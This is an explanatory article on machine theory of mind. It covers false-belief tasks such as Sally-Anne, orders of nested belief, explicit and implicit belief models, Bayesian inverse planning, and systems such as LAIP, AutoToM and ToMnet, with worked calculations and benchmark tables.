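# Machine theory of mind: explicit belief modelling in AI agents and its effect on generalisation

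## What it means for a machine to model beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to predict behaviour from them. For example, someone who sees a colleague patting their coat pockets at a locked door supposes that the colleague wants to get in and thinks the key is in the coat. Machine theory of mind is the attempt to give computer programs the same ability, for instance so that self-driving cars can anticipate what people on the road will do. The field has developed without an agreed formal definition of its subject. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that researchers have been "shooting in the dark" with partial models, each based on its own unstated definition, and proposes a formal one. Most researchers borrow their concepts and tests from psychology.

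The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether chimpanzees attribute mental states. They called such a system of inferences a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videos of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas that were overhead, outside the bars, or behind a box, which in one video was weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer then left the room, and Sarah chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement block problem. Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that Sarah took the person to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They also considered simpler explanations, for example that she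 was completing a familiar sequence or choosing what she would have done herself.

### The false-belief task

None of those videos required the person to be wrong about anything, and several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw this as a problem. Bloom and German (2000) illustrate it in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose an observer knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees somebody looking for food. The observer can predict from the chocolate's location alone that the person will search the basket, without considering what the person believes. When the person's belief is true, the facts and the belief lead to the same prediction. The predictions differ only when the person is mistaken, which is why a false belief became the standard test.

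Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the first such test for children in 1983. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith adapted it into the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

Sally last saw the marble in the basket. She did not see Anne move it to the box, and nobody has told her, so she believes it is still in the basket and will look there. An observer who answers "box" when asked where Sally will look has given the marble's actual location instead of the place where Sally believes it is. Experimenters usually add control questions, such as where the marble really is and where Sally put it, to identify children who have merely lost track of the story.

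Three-year-olds typically give the wrong answer when asked where someone with a false belief thinks an object is. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that preschool children move from below-chance to above-chance performance as they grow older. A child who guessed between two places would be right about half the time, but the younger children do worse because they keep naming the place where the object really is.

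Failing the task is weak evidence that a child lacks theory of mind. Bloom and German point out that the child also has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a version that involves no false beliefs, in which the experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows. Bloom and German do consider success informative, and say it would be "big news" if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed.

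A machine can pass a psychological test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this with the mirror test, in which an animal counts as recognising itself if it sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. Similarly, a program could pass the standard Sally-Anne task by always naming the first place mentioned in the story. A rule like this, which gives the right answers on a dataset without the reasoning the dataset is meant to test, is a shortcut. Hu and colleagues therefore separate two questions that researchers often conflate, whether a model gives the answers people give and whether it computes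 them the way people do.

### Orders of belief

Beliefs can be about other beliefs. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" describes a first-order belief, and "Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" a second-order one. A question about the plain facts counts as order zero.

*Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) describes how to turn the first-order story into a second-order one. Its characters are a brother and sister with some chocolate, but the same change works for Sally and Anne. Sally passes the window and sees Anne moving the marble to the box, but Anne doesn't notice her. The test question is then where Anne thinks Sally will look for the marble.

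Sally now knows that the marble is in the box. Anne does not know that Sally was watching, so she still thinks Sally believes it is in the basket, and the answer is "basket". Both are right about where the marble is, and the only false belief is Anne's belief about what Sally believes.

The wrong answer to this question, "box", is hard to interpret because the marble is in the box and Sally will also look there. The observer may have ignored everybody's beliefs or worked out only Sally's. A modified version avoids this problem by adding a third location. While both girls are out, their mother moves the marble from the box to a cupboard.

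| Question | Order | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | Zero | Cupboard |
| Where will Sally look? | First | Box |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | Second | Basket |

Arslan and colleagues gave stories of this form to 72 children aged five and six, who answered only 17% of the second-order questions correctly. Of the wrong answers, 65% were the first-order answer and 29% the real location, so most of the errors came from children who had modelled one person's belief but not another person's belief about it. The same design is useful for testing a program, but the crude rule "name the first place mentioned" also produces the correct second-order answer, "basket". That rule gets the first-order question about the same story wrong, so asking both questions can detect it.

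Nesting can go on indefinitely in principle, though Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps were enough to make people uncomfortable. Outside a test, an agent also has to work out whether another person's beliefs matter at all and, if so, how deep to go. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, treat this decision as a separate step before any inference about beliefs. They argue that written tests mostly skip it, since a question that begins "Where does Anne think Sally..." reveals the required depth. When they asked language models to name the order of each question in two sets of false-belief problems, GPT-4o was nearly perfect, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo struggled.

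### Explicit and implicit belief models

Two agents can arrive at the answer "basket" to the first-order question in different ways. One keeps a table with the entries "marble: box", "Anne: box" and "Sally: basket". When something happens in the story, the agent updates the entries of the characters who saw it, and it looks up Sally's entry when asked about her. The other agent is a neural network that takes in the text of the story and outputs "basket", with no part set aside for what Sally believes.

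The agent with the table has an explicit belief model, a part of the system that represents another agent's beliefs as variables that someone can read and change separately. The network has at most an implicit belief model, in which information about Sally's belief is spread through its general computation, with no dedicated variable.

The difference matters in practice when someone wants to test a counterfactual. If someone changes "Sally: basket" to "Sally: drawer" in the first agent's table, the agent predicts that Sally will go to the drawer, and the rest of the table stays the same. The nearest equivalent with the network is to rewrite the story and run it again.

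In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a system that models beliefs explicitly. It uses small neural networks, with no language model, to observe simulated pedestrians moving among 24 places. For each place, the system estimates the probability that the pedestrian believes it is open. Another component predicts the pedestrian's destination from these estimates, an estimate of the pedestrian's preferences, and the path so far. When the researchers marked a place as closed in a pedestrian's beliefs, the predicted chance of going there fell, "though in a complex way".

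One of the comparison models was trained to output the same belief estimates, but it predicts the destination from other internal quantities. An engineer can read and overwrite its estimates without changing the prediction, because the prediction does not depend on them. This helps sharpen the definition by distinguishing a belief variable that the model uses to make its prediction from one that is only a readout.

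"Explicit" describes where a belief is stored, not whether it is correct, so an agent can keep a table of beliefs with the wrong entry for Sally. Beliefs can also be represented implicitly. Hu and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Jamali and colleagues found information about true and false beliefs in the internal representations of language models. The implicit approach is also more convenient. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey of agents designed around beliefs, desires and intentions, it is growing in popularity, and current systems mostly implement it by prompting a language model to extract and process beliefs. However, an agent's answers can't show whether it is using an implicit belief model or a shortcut as long as both produce "basket".

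### Training a language model on belief questions

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, which probably includes the Sally-Anne story many times. Most experiments that further train models for theory of mind use small models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

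Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further to reproduce given answers. The researcher supplies a story, a question and the correct answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more probable. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 3,200 questions. The training answers included no worked reasoning.

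In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts and is rewarded when the final answer is correct. The rewards are "verifiable" because a program can check the answer, here by looking for the word "basket". Lu and colleagues trained the same models this way too, with sixteen attempts per question. An attempt scored 3 if it set out its reasoning and answer in the required format and the answer was correct, −1 if the format was right but the answer was wrong, and −3 if the format was wrong, whatever the answer.

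The procedure then compares each attempt's score with the average for that question. If four of the sixteen attempts are correct and twelve are well formed but wrong, the average is (4 × 3 − 12 × 1) / 16 = 0. The correct attempts score 3 points above average and the wrong ones 1 point below, so training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen attempts earn the same score, the model learns nothing from the question.

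Neither method takes account of how the agent reached its answer. The answer "basket" is scored the same whether the agent worked out what Sally saw or used a shortcut. Researchers have to find out afterwards what the agent learned, by changing the material and seeing whether its answers are still correct.

### Five tests of generalisation

A good score is stronger evidence when the test material is further from the training material. If a model has trained on Sally-Anne stories with questions up to the third order, researchers can test it at five distances from that material, in roughly increasing difficulty.

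1. New items of the same kind. The same story generator supplies new names, rooms and objects. Success rules out memorised answers and not much more, since any shortcut that worked in training works here too.
2. Higher orders of belief. Lu and colleagues trained on orders zero to three and reserved all 600 of their fourth-order questions for testing. A model that has learned a separate recipe for each depth should fail, and one that has learned a step it can repeat should pass.
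3. A new question format. The story stays the same, but the question is now what Sally will say, or whether she knows where the marble is, when in training it was always where she will look. Failure suggests that the skill hangs on a form of words.
4. A new dataset. Other people wrote the stories, with other conventions and perhaps other kinds of belief. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* describes an experiment of this type: the 2025 paper covers a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, with one whole benchmark and selected tasks from two others held back for testing. So much changes at once that a failure is hard to trace to a cause.
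5. Unrelated tasks. Lu and colleagues used 1,319 mathematics problems. Nobody expects stories about marbles to teach arithmetic, so the main concern is whether the model has got worse.

All but the first are out-of-distribution tests, which use material that differs in kind from the training data. They are not strictly ordered by difficulty. After reinforcement learning, the 0.5-billion-parameter model of Lu and colleagues correctly answered 86% of the fourth-order questions, which were about a familiar type of story. It correctly answered only 54% of the questions in ToMi, a separate dataset with an unfamiliar type of story and belief questions that go no deeper than the second order.

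Someone who says that theory-of-mind training leaves a model "less general" may therefore mean that the model cannot handle deeper beliefs, depends on a form of question, depends on one dataset, or has become worse at something like mathematics. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The score before training also matters. The 54% on ToMi is well below 86%, but the same model scored 29% before training, so it improved on unfamiliar stories too, though by less. A real loss, which researchers call negative transfer, is a fall in performance on one task caused by training on another. Lu and colleagues found neither a fall nor a gain on the mathematics problems after reinforcement learning.

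## Inferring beliefs from actions by Bayesian inverse planning

In the Sally-Anne task, the experimenter tells the observer what Sally saw, but an observer watching people on a street has to infer their beliefs from their actions. Inverse planning does this using an ordinary planning program, which computes the rational actions for an agent with given beliefs and desires. Inverse planning runs that computation for many candidate beliefs and desires and favours those whose plans match the observed actions.

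Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) proposed Bayesian inverse planning as a model of how people infer goals and other mental states. Their *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011) models beliefs and desires together and allows the beliefs to be false. Its opening example is Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. Perhaps he was almost sure it would be closed but needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box. All three explanations are consistent with his walk to the library, so an observer needs a way to weigh them.

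### The rule and its terms

Bayes' rule does the weighing. Let *a* be the observed action, *b* a candidate belief and *d* a candidate desire. Then

P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability that the agent has this belief and desire, given the action. P(b, d) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to the pair before seeing the action. P(a | b, d) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that belief and desire would take that action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies prior by likelihood for every candidate pair, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 1.

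Planning comes in through the likelihood. For each candidate pair, the modeller works out the value Q(a) of every available action, which is the reward the agent can expect after taking it, minus costs such as walking. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest value. But real people sometimes dither or take a wrong turn, and under perfect rationality a single odd step would rule out the true explanation for good. Baker and colleagues therefore assume an agent who usually chooses well:

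P(a | b, d) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. This is called the noisy-rationality, Boltzmann or softmax likelihood, and β controls how reliably the agent picks the best action. Suppose a person can enter a nearby cafe or walk on to a farther one, and entering is better by 2.9 units of value. With β = 1, the probability of walking on is 1 / (1 + exp(2.9)), or about 0.05. With β = 2, it drops to about 0.003. With β = 0, both actions are equally likely whatever the person wants, so the observer learns nothing from the choice.

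### When a false belief is the best explanation

Cafe A is close by, and cafe B is farther down the street. The observer knows that cafe A is open. Someone walks past A towards B. The observer considers three hypotheses about this person and at first thinks it fairly likely that the person prefers A.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of walking past A | Prior | Posterior | Prior after past visits | Posterior after past visits |
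|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, thinks it open | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Prefers A, thinks it closed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Prefers B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

With the first set of priors, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.03, 0.09 and 0.27. Dividing each by their sum, 0.39, gives the posteriors. The most probable explanation is that the person prefers B. The false belief has become more probable than it was, but it is still much less probable than the preference.

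Now suppose the observer has often seen this person at A, which changes the priors to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 but leaves the likelihoods of the walk unchanged. The products are 0.0425, 0.09 and 0.045, so the false belief has the highest posterior probability, at about 0.51.

The calculation compares only the hypotheses on the list. If the observer had never thought of "prefers A, thinks it closed", it would have given 0.49 to the first hypothesis and 0.51 to the third. The observer could not have told from those figures that the best explanation was missing.

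### Tests against human judgement

The cafe example has one action and a belief that stays fixed. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested the method on whole paths, along which the agent's beliefs change. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck, but a building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for a Mexican truck, though there isn't one in the scene.

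To reach that conclusion, the model breaks the likelihood into what the student can see from where he stands, how he updates his beliefs after seeing it, and what he then does given his desires. The underlying framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes an agent that cannot see the full state of the world and so plans with a probability for each possible state. Until he rounds the corner, the student can believe the Mexican truck is probably there, which makes the detour worthwhile. Once he sees the Lebanese truck there instead, he no longer has a reason for the detour.

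Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues also tested a version in which the student always knows where the trucks are. Its correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A third model used no mental states and predicted ratings directly from features of the student's movement, with ten weights fitted to the data. It predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77) but the desire ratings much worse (0.62). The belief ratings alone therefore could not distinguish inverse planning from a set of movement cues.

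In a second experiment, 176 participants saw only the path of somebody looking for food and had to work out where three carts were. The full model needed no changes for this question except a refitted β, and its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.91. The movement model needed 48 weights, and its correlation was 0.61.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP, which extends the POMDP framework to agents who model each other. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent has beliefs about an "interactive state", which consists of the physical world, another agent's level-0 belief and that agent's goal. A level-2 agent has beliefs about another agent's level-1 belief, and so on. For example, Sally, who thinks about the marble, is at level 0, and Anne, who thinks about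 what Sally believes, is at level 1.

Under this definition, the number of possible beliefs grows rapidly with each level, because each level's beliefs are probability distributions over everything the level below might believe. For example, if a cafe is either open or closed and only the probabilities 0, ½ and 1 are allowed, a level-0 agent has three possible beliefs (certainly open, certainly closed, or fifty-fifty). A level-1 agent must consider two states of the cafe combined with three possible beliefs of the other agent, which gives six combinations and 21 ways to spread the probability over them. At level 2 there are 42 combinations and 903 possible beliefs, and at level 3 there are more than 1.6 million possible beliefs.

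These counts exclude goals, and they would grow faster with finer probabilities. The modeller must also plan more at each level, since predicting what Anne will do may require predicting what Sally will do under each belief Anne might attribute to her. Baker and colleagues note that optimal POMDP planning is intractable in general, even for a single agent, so they used approximate solvers for their small campus.

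### An explicit model of speakers against language models

Limiting recursive reasoning to a few levels reduces computation. The Rational Speech Act model does this for conversation, starting with an imagined listener who takes words literally. A speaker chooses words by a softmax over how well they would inform that listener, minus the effort of saying them. The real listener then infers from the words what the speaker probably believes.

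Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, compared a model of this kind with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which have no dedicated belief variables. In a typical item, Paul asks whether John knows that Julian dances salsa, and the question is whether Paul is certain that Julian does. The answer depends partly on the verb, because asking whether John *knows* something usually suggests that it is true. It also depends on background knowledge, and the items came with a fact that made the statement more or less likely, such as that Julian is Cuban or that he is German.

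The explicit model predicted human ratings better than the language models did. Pan and Bergen compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit and penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. The explicit model scored 222, against 309 for GPT-4, 342 for GPT-4o and 380 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding the explicit model's predictions to those of any of the language models improved the fit significantly, but adding a language model's predictions to the explicit model's did not.

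They conclude that explicit belief representations "might be necessary" for inferences like people's, but the comparison does not support a claim that strong. Earlier work had estimated the explicit model's three free parameters from human ratings of the same kind of sentence, whereas the language models answered from a prompt alone. The comparison also covered only two verbs, "know" and "think", and which model came closest to people's ratings depended on the verb. For "know", GPT-4's ratings did not differ significantly from people's, while the explicit model's were too high. The result does show that a small model with explicit beliefs can capture patterns in human judgement that these three language models missed.

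### What carries over to a new situation and what does not

The rule is very general. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) mentions successful uses of the same inversion in navigation, social interaction and inferring people's preferences. However, everything the rule operates on must be supplied separately. For the 2011 version of the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues drew the campus as a grid, specified which moves were possible and what the student could see from each point, subtracted one unit for each action, and let the value of each truck range from −20 to 100, a range they chose to suit the size of the map. These settings would not help with modelling a florist or a chess player.

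Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that each probabilistic model in this tradition so far describes a particular agent in a particular task, and that much of its content has nothing to do with minds. For example, a model of someone in a maze includes the fact that walls are solid, and a model of a tic-tac-toe player includes the rules of the game. The paper proposes putting the part these models share into a programming language called memo, with constructs such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses", and writing a short program for each new situation. This precisely separates the general theory from the particular model, but researchers currently still write each program themselves.

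Researchers have tried to automate the rest in two ways. One is to train a neural module to estimate beliefs. The other is to use an existing language model, which has broad knowledge of everyday life, to supply the hypotheses and probabilities that a modeller would otherwise provide. This second approach keeps Bayes' rule as a separate calculation, whereas a prompting method leaves the whole inference to the language model.

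### Language models as a source of likelihoods

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) built LAIP, a system of this second kind. The language model first lists hypotheses about what an agent prefers and can also assign each a prior. At every step, it uses a separate query for each hypothesis to estimate how likely each possible action would be in the agent's situation if that hypothesis were true. When the agent acts, ordinary code applies Bayes' rule, and the posterior becomes the prior for the next step.

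LAIP was tested on a variant of the food-truck task. An agent passes up a Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see whether a Japanese one is open, then returns and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the natural conclusion is that the agent likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. With GPT-4o and a list of 20 hypotheses, LAIP gave this ranking a probability of 48%, compared with 1% when GPT-4o was asked directly. If the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned away anyway, LAIP correctly gave the ranking a much lower probability, 0.3%.

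A second study tested seven language models, from LLaMA 3-8B to GPT-4o, on ten paths and compared the results with an exact Bayesian calculation. LAIP's posteriors correlated with the exact ones for all seven models, at 0.94 for GPT-4o and at least 0.55 for the others. When the language models had to do the final Bayesian step themselves, the correlation remained significant for only three, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3-70B. Some smaller models could therefore supply usable likelihoods but failed to combine them, and doing that step in a few lines of code made up for much of this weakness.

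In that study, however, Gelpí and colleagues gave every system the same hypotheses and a fixed set of actions. The high correlations are therefore evidence about likelihoods, but little evidence of whether a language model can come up with the right hypotheses. A much smaller experiment tested that ability. In it, Carol has to guess what food her colleague Alice likes from four scenes. In three of them, illness or a lack of options keeps Alice from eating what she prefers. LAIP assigned a probability of 37% to Alice's true tastes, Thai and Indian food, compared with 5% for the language model alone.

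Results are more mixed on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people searching for things in an apartment. LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% of the questions about goals correctly, compared with 34% for GPT-4 alone and 74% for people. But when the person being watched had a false belief, LAIP scored only 46.6%, barely above the 42.7% for GPT-4 alone. An earlier hybrid with a hand-built agent model scored 68% on those questions. This gap is serious because inverse planning is supposed to handle false beliefs especially well.

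### Choosing the model automatically

LAIP always reasons about the same kinds of variable. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) goes further by selecting which mental states to include. It uses GPT-4o as its language model.

1. The language model reads the story and arranges the visible facts, actions and utterances on a timeline.
2. It proposes the smallest agent model that could answer the question, using only the last moment of the story.
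3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as what the character saw or believes, and the system discards the implausible ones.
4. It estimates the separate conditional probabilities, and ordinary arithmetic combines them into a posterior.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds a variable or an earlier moment and tries again.

The test in the last step uses a utility score, −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables). H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the answer is certain and about 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The system stops when the score reaches −0.693.

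In one story, Kavya, a florist, wants to make a beautiful bouquet. A monkey damages her roses without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. The first model contains only what Kavya observed and what she believes. Nothing in the story indicates whether she saw the damage, so the probability that she thinks the roses are fresh is 0.5 and the score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. This is just too low, so the system adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so the probability rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195.

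For questions about nested beliefs, Zhang and colleagues use sampling to keep the number of possibilities from growing too quickly. The system draws one possible state from the outer character's belief, treats it as the inner character's actual world, and repeats this down to level 0. This method ignores the other states the outer character might have considered possible.

AutoToM was tested on five sets of questions. ToMi and Hi-ToM use stories about characters moving objects, and Hi-ToM includes questions up to the fourth order. BigToM has more varied everyday stories. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM combine video with text, and the latter is about people interacting. BIP-ALM and LIMP are earlier hybrids with hand-built agent models, and they also ran on GPT-4o in these tests. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

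| Test set | GPT-4o alone | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | BIP-ALM | LIMP | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 78.0 | 55.6 | 44.6 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 82.8 | 50.3 | 61.7 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 | 83.0 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 82.6 | 33.9 | 76.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 73.5 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 72.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 74.2 | 42.1 | 48.9 | 82.4 |

LIMP, a hand-built system, scored 76.6% on MuMA-ToM, the benchmark it was designed for, but only 6.5% on Hi-ToM. AutoToM stayed above 70% on all five benchmarks without any redesign. Its flexibility accounts for part of this, because its average fell to 72.6% when it had to use a standard POMDP for every question. Its advantage over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was smaller and disappeared on two of the benchmarks. All these language models date from early 2025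 or before, so current ones may compare differently.

AutoToM was still less accurate on questions about more deeply nested beliefs. On Hi-ToM, its accuracy fell from 95% on factual questions to 55% on fourth-order ones. On the fourth-order questions, GPT-4o on its own scored 25%, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 77.5%.

AutoToM also did well on written descriptions of the food-truck animations. Its estimates of the student's beliefs had a correlation of 0.73 with people's estimates, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o's. In a simulated household, a helper that used AutoToM to guess its partner's goal sped up the work by 27.7%, compared with 6.8% using GPT-4o's guesses and 6.3% using random ones.

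### How much of the limit remains

Systems like these do not require anyone to draw a grid or assign a value to each food truck, but they still depend on some of the modeller's assumptions. AutoToM picks its variables from a short list of observations, beliefs, goals and beliefs about other agents, which Zhang and colleagues took from earlier models of decision-making. It has no variable for emotion, for example. AutoToM also replaces the softmax over computed values with the language model's own estimate of how likely an action is. This works in any setting that can be described in words, but it removes the explicit rewards and costs that a researcher could inspect in the food-truck model.

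Language models may also supply poor priors. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models broadly follow Bayes' rule when they predict biased coins, and that their errors come mainly from badly calibrated priors. Predicting coins is very different from inferring mental states, but in the cafe example changing the priors was enough to change the conclusion from "prefers B" to "thinks A is closed". Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses about people, which the calculation would treat like any others.

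Computation also limits these methods. AutoToM made an average of 27 language model calls per question, and LAIP makes one call per hypothesis at every step.

Finally, AutoToM's stopping rule is based on confidence, so the system can stop at a wrong answer. With two hidden variables and two possible answers, it stops as soon as one answer reaches a probability of about 64%, even if that probability rests on a misreading of the story. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a chef named Kofi puts peanut butter in a soup, an apprentice swaps it for tomato paste, and Kofi goes on cooking. AutoToM wrongly recorded that Kofi had seen the tomato paste and concluded that he believed it was in the soup. Because the observation was a separate variable, a user could find the mistake in the system's explanation and point it out. AutoToM then recalculated and gave the right answer, peanut butter.

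## Neural agents with a separate belief module

Inverse planning needs a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, either written by a modeller or supplied by a language model. A neural network can instead learn to predict agents from records of their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach with ToMnet. ToMnet contains no language model, and its inputs are small grids and the paths that simulated agents take through them.

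### ToMnet and its embeddings

ToMnet consists of three networks trained together. The character network condenses an agent's paths from earlier episodes into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures how this agent differs from others. The mental-state network condenses the agent's path so far in the current episode into a second embedding. The prediction network combines both embeddings with the current state of the grid and outputs probabilities for the agent's next step, the object it will take and the squares it will visit. Training improves these predictions without using labels for what the agent wants or believes.

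Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the Sally-Anne task on the grid. Each agent preferred one of four coloured objects but had to reach a star first, and it could see only a 5×5 window around itself. When it reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the objects would swap places. If they swapped out of view, the agent still turned back towards the place where it had last seen its preferred object. ToMnet received the whole grid, including the swap, but it mostly avoided predicting from the object's real location, the mistake young children make on the Sally-Anne task. When the swap was in view, ToMnet predicted a much lower chance that the agent would turn back. A distant swap had little effect on its predictions, though somewhat more than it had on the agents' actual behaviour. None of the test agents had appeared in training.

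The pattern was much the same when ToMnet's training included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that an implicit grasp of false belief can arise simply from observing competent agents. A simpler explanation is that ToMnet learned a rule that things far from an agent barely affect its next step. A rule with one fixed distance can't fully explain the results, because in another experiment some agents could see farther than others, and ToMnet's predictions varied accordingly. A rule that adjusted the distance for each agent would still fit.

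These predictions do not reveal which beliefs ToMnet attributes to an agent. No number in the mental-state embedding stands for "the blue object is on the left". The embedding only has to be useful for predicting behaviour, so it can mix information about beliefs with anything else that helps, and it may omit a belief that has no immediate effect on behaviour. For the more complex agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues found little structure in the character embeddings until they penalised the amount of information the embeddings carried. Separate dimensions then matched how far an agent could see and which object it preferred, which are lasting traits rather than beliefs about where something is.

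ToMnet has a separate output for beliefs. The simulated agents were trained to report where they took each object to be, and ToMnet was trained to predict those reports. However, ToMnet does not use this output to predict actions. The method also requires other agents' beliefs as training labels, which are rarely available outside a simulation. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) cites Julian Jara-Ettinger's observation that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant.

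### Making the prediction pass through beliefs

Doering and colleagues kept the labels, but in their pedestrian model, Structured Machine Theory of Mind, the belief estimates feed into the prediction.

The pedestrians' 24 possible destinations include four for each of six activities: attending class, getting food, studying, socialising, exercising and resting at home. All 24 places are always open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that some are closed. The simulator follows a simple causal graph:

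preferences → activity → destination ← beliefs
destination → path

It first samples an activity according to the pedestrian's preferences. Then it chooses a destination for that activity, leaving out any place the pedestrian believes is closed, and generates a nearly shortest path there. Suppose someone looking for food chooses among four places with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If they think the first is closed, dividing the other three probabilities by their sum gives 60%, 30% and 10%.

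The model infers a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from their paths using three transformer encoders, networks that turn a sequence into an embedding. One encodes ten past trips, another encodes five recent trips, and the third encodes the current path so far. The model estimates preferences from the past trips. It estimates beliefs from the past and recent trips together, because someone who usually goes to one gym but has not been there lately may think it is closed.

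The last component predicts the destination from three inputs, the 24 estimated preferences, the 24 estimated beliefs and the embedding of the current path. This is the bottleneck. Information from earlier trips can reach the prediction only as an estimate of what the pedestrian likes or believes. Training minimises

L = L(destination) + L(desires) + 5 × L(beliefs)

The first term penalises assigning a low probability to the true destination. The second measures how far the estimated preferences are from the true ones, and the third penalises wrong estimates of which places the pedestrian believes are open. Because false beliefs are rare, the third term weights errors about places believed closed five times as heavily.

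### Separating the labels from the module

The training data came from 15 pedestrians with eight patterns of belief, one of which contained no false beliefs. Doering and colleagues tested the model on new trips by the same pedestrians, on 15 new pedestrians, and on two patterns of belief excluded from training. The table gives the percentage of destinations each model predicted correctly when given half the path.

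| Model | Same people | New people | Same people, new beliefs | New people, new beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-visited place | 12.3 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 14.2 |
| Current path only | 28.0 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 27.5 |
| Path and past trips | 31.5 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 28.3 |
| Path, past trips and labels, no bottleneck | 31.5 | 27.5 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Full model with bottleneck | 36.3 | 36.1 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Bayesian inverse planning | 34.8 | 40.4 | 34.0 | 39.8 |

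The Bayesian program assumes, correctly, that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. This assumption matters more as the path gets longer. By the end of the path, the program was right 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model on the same people.

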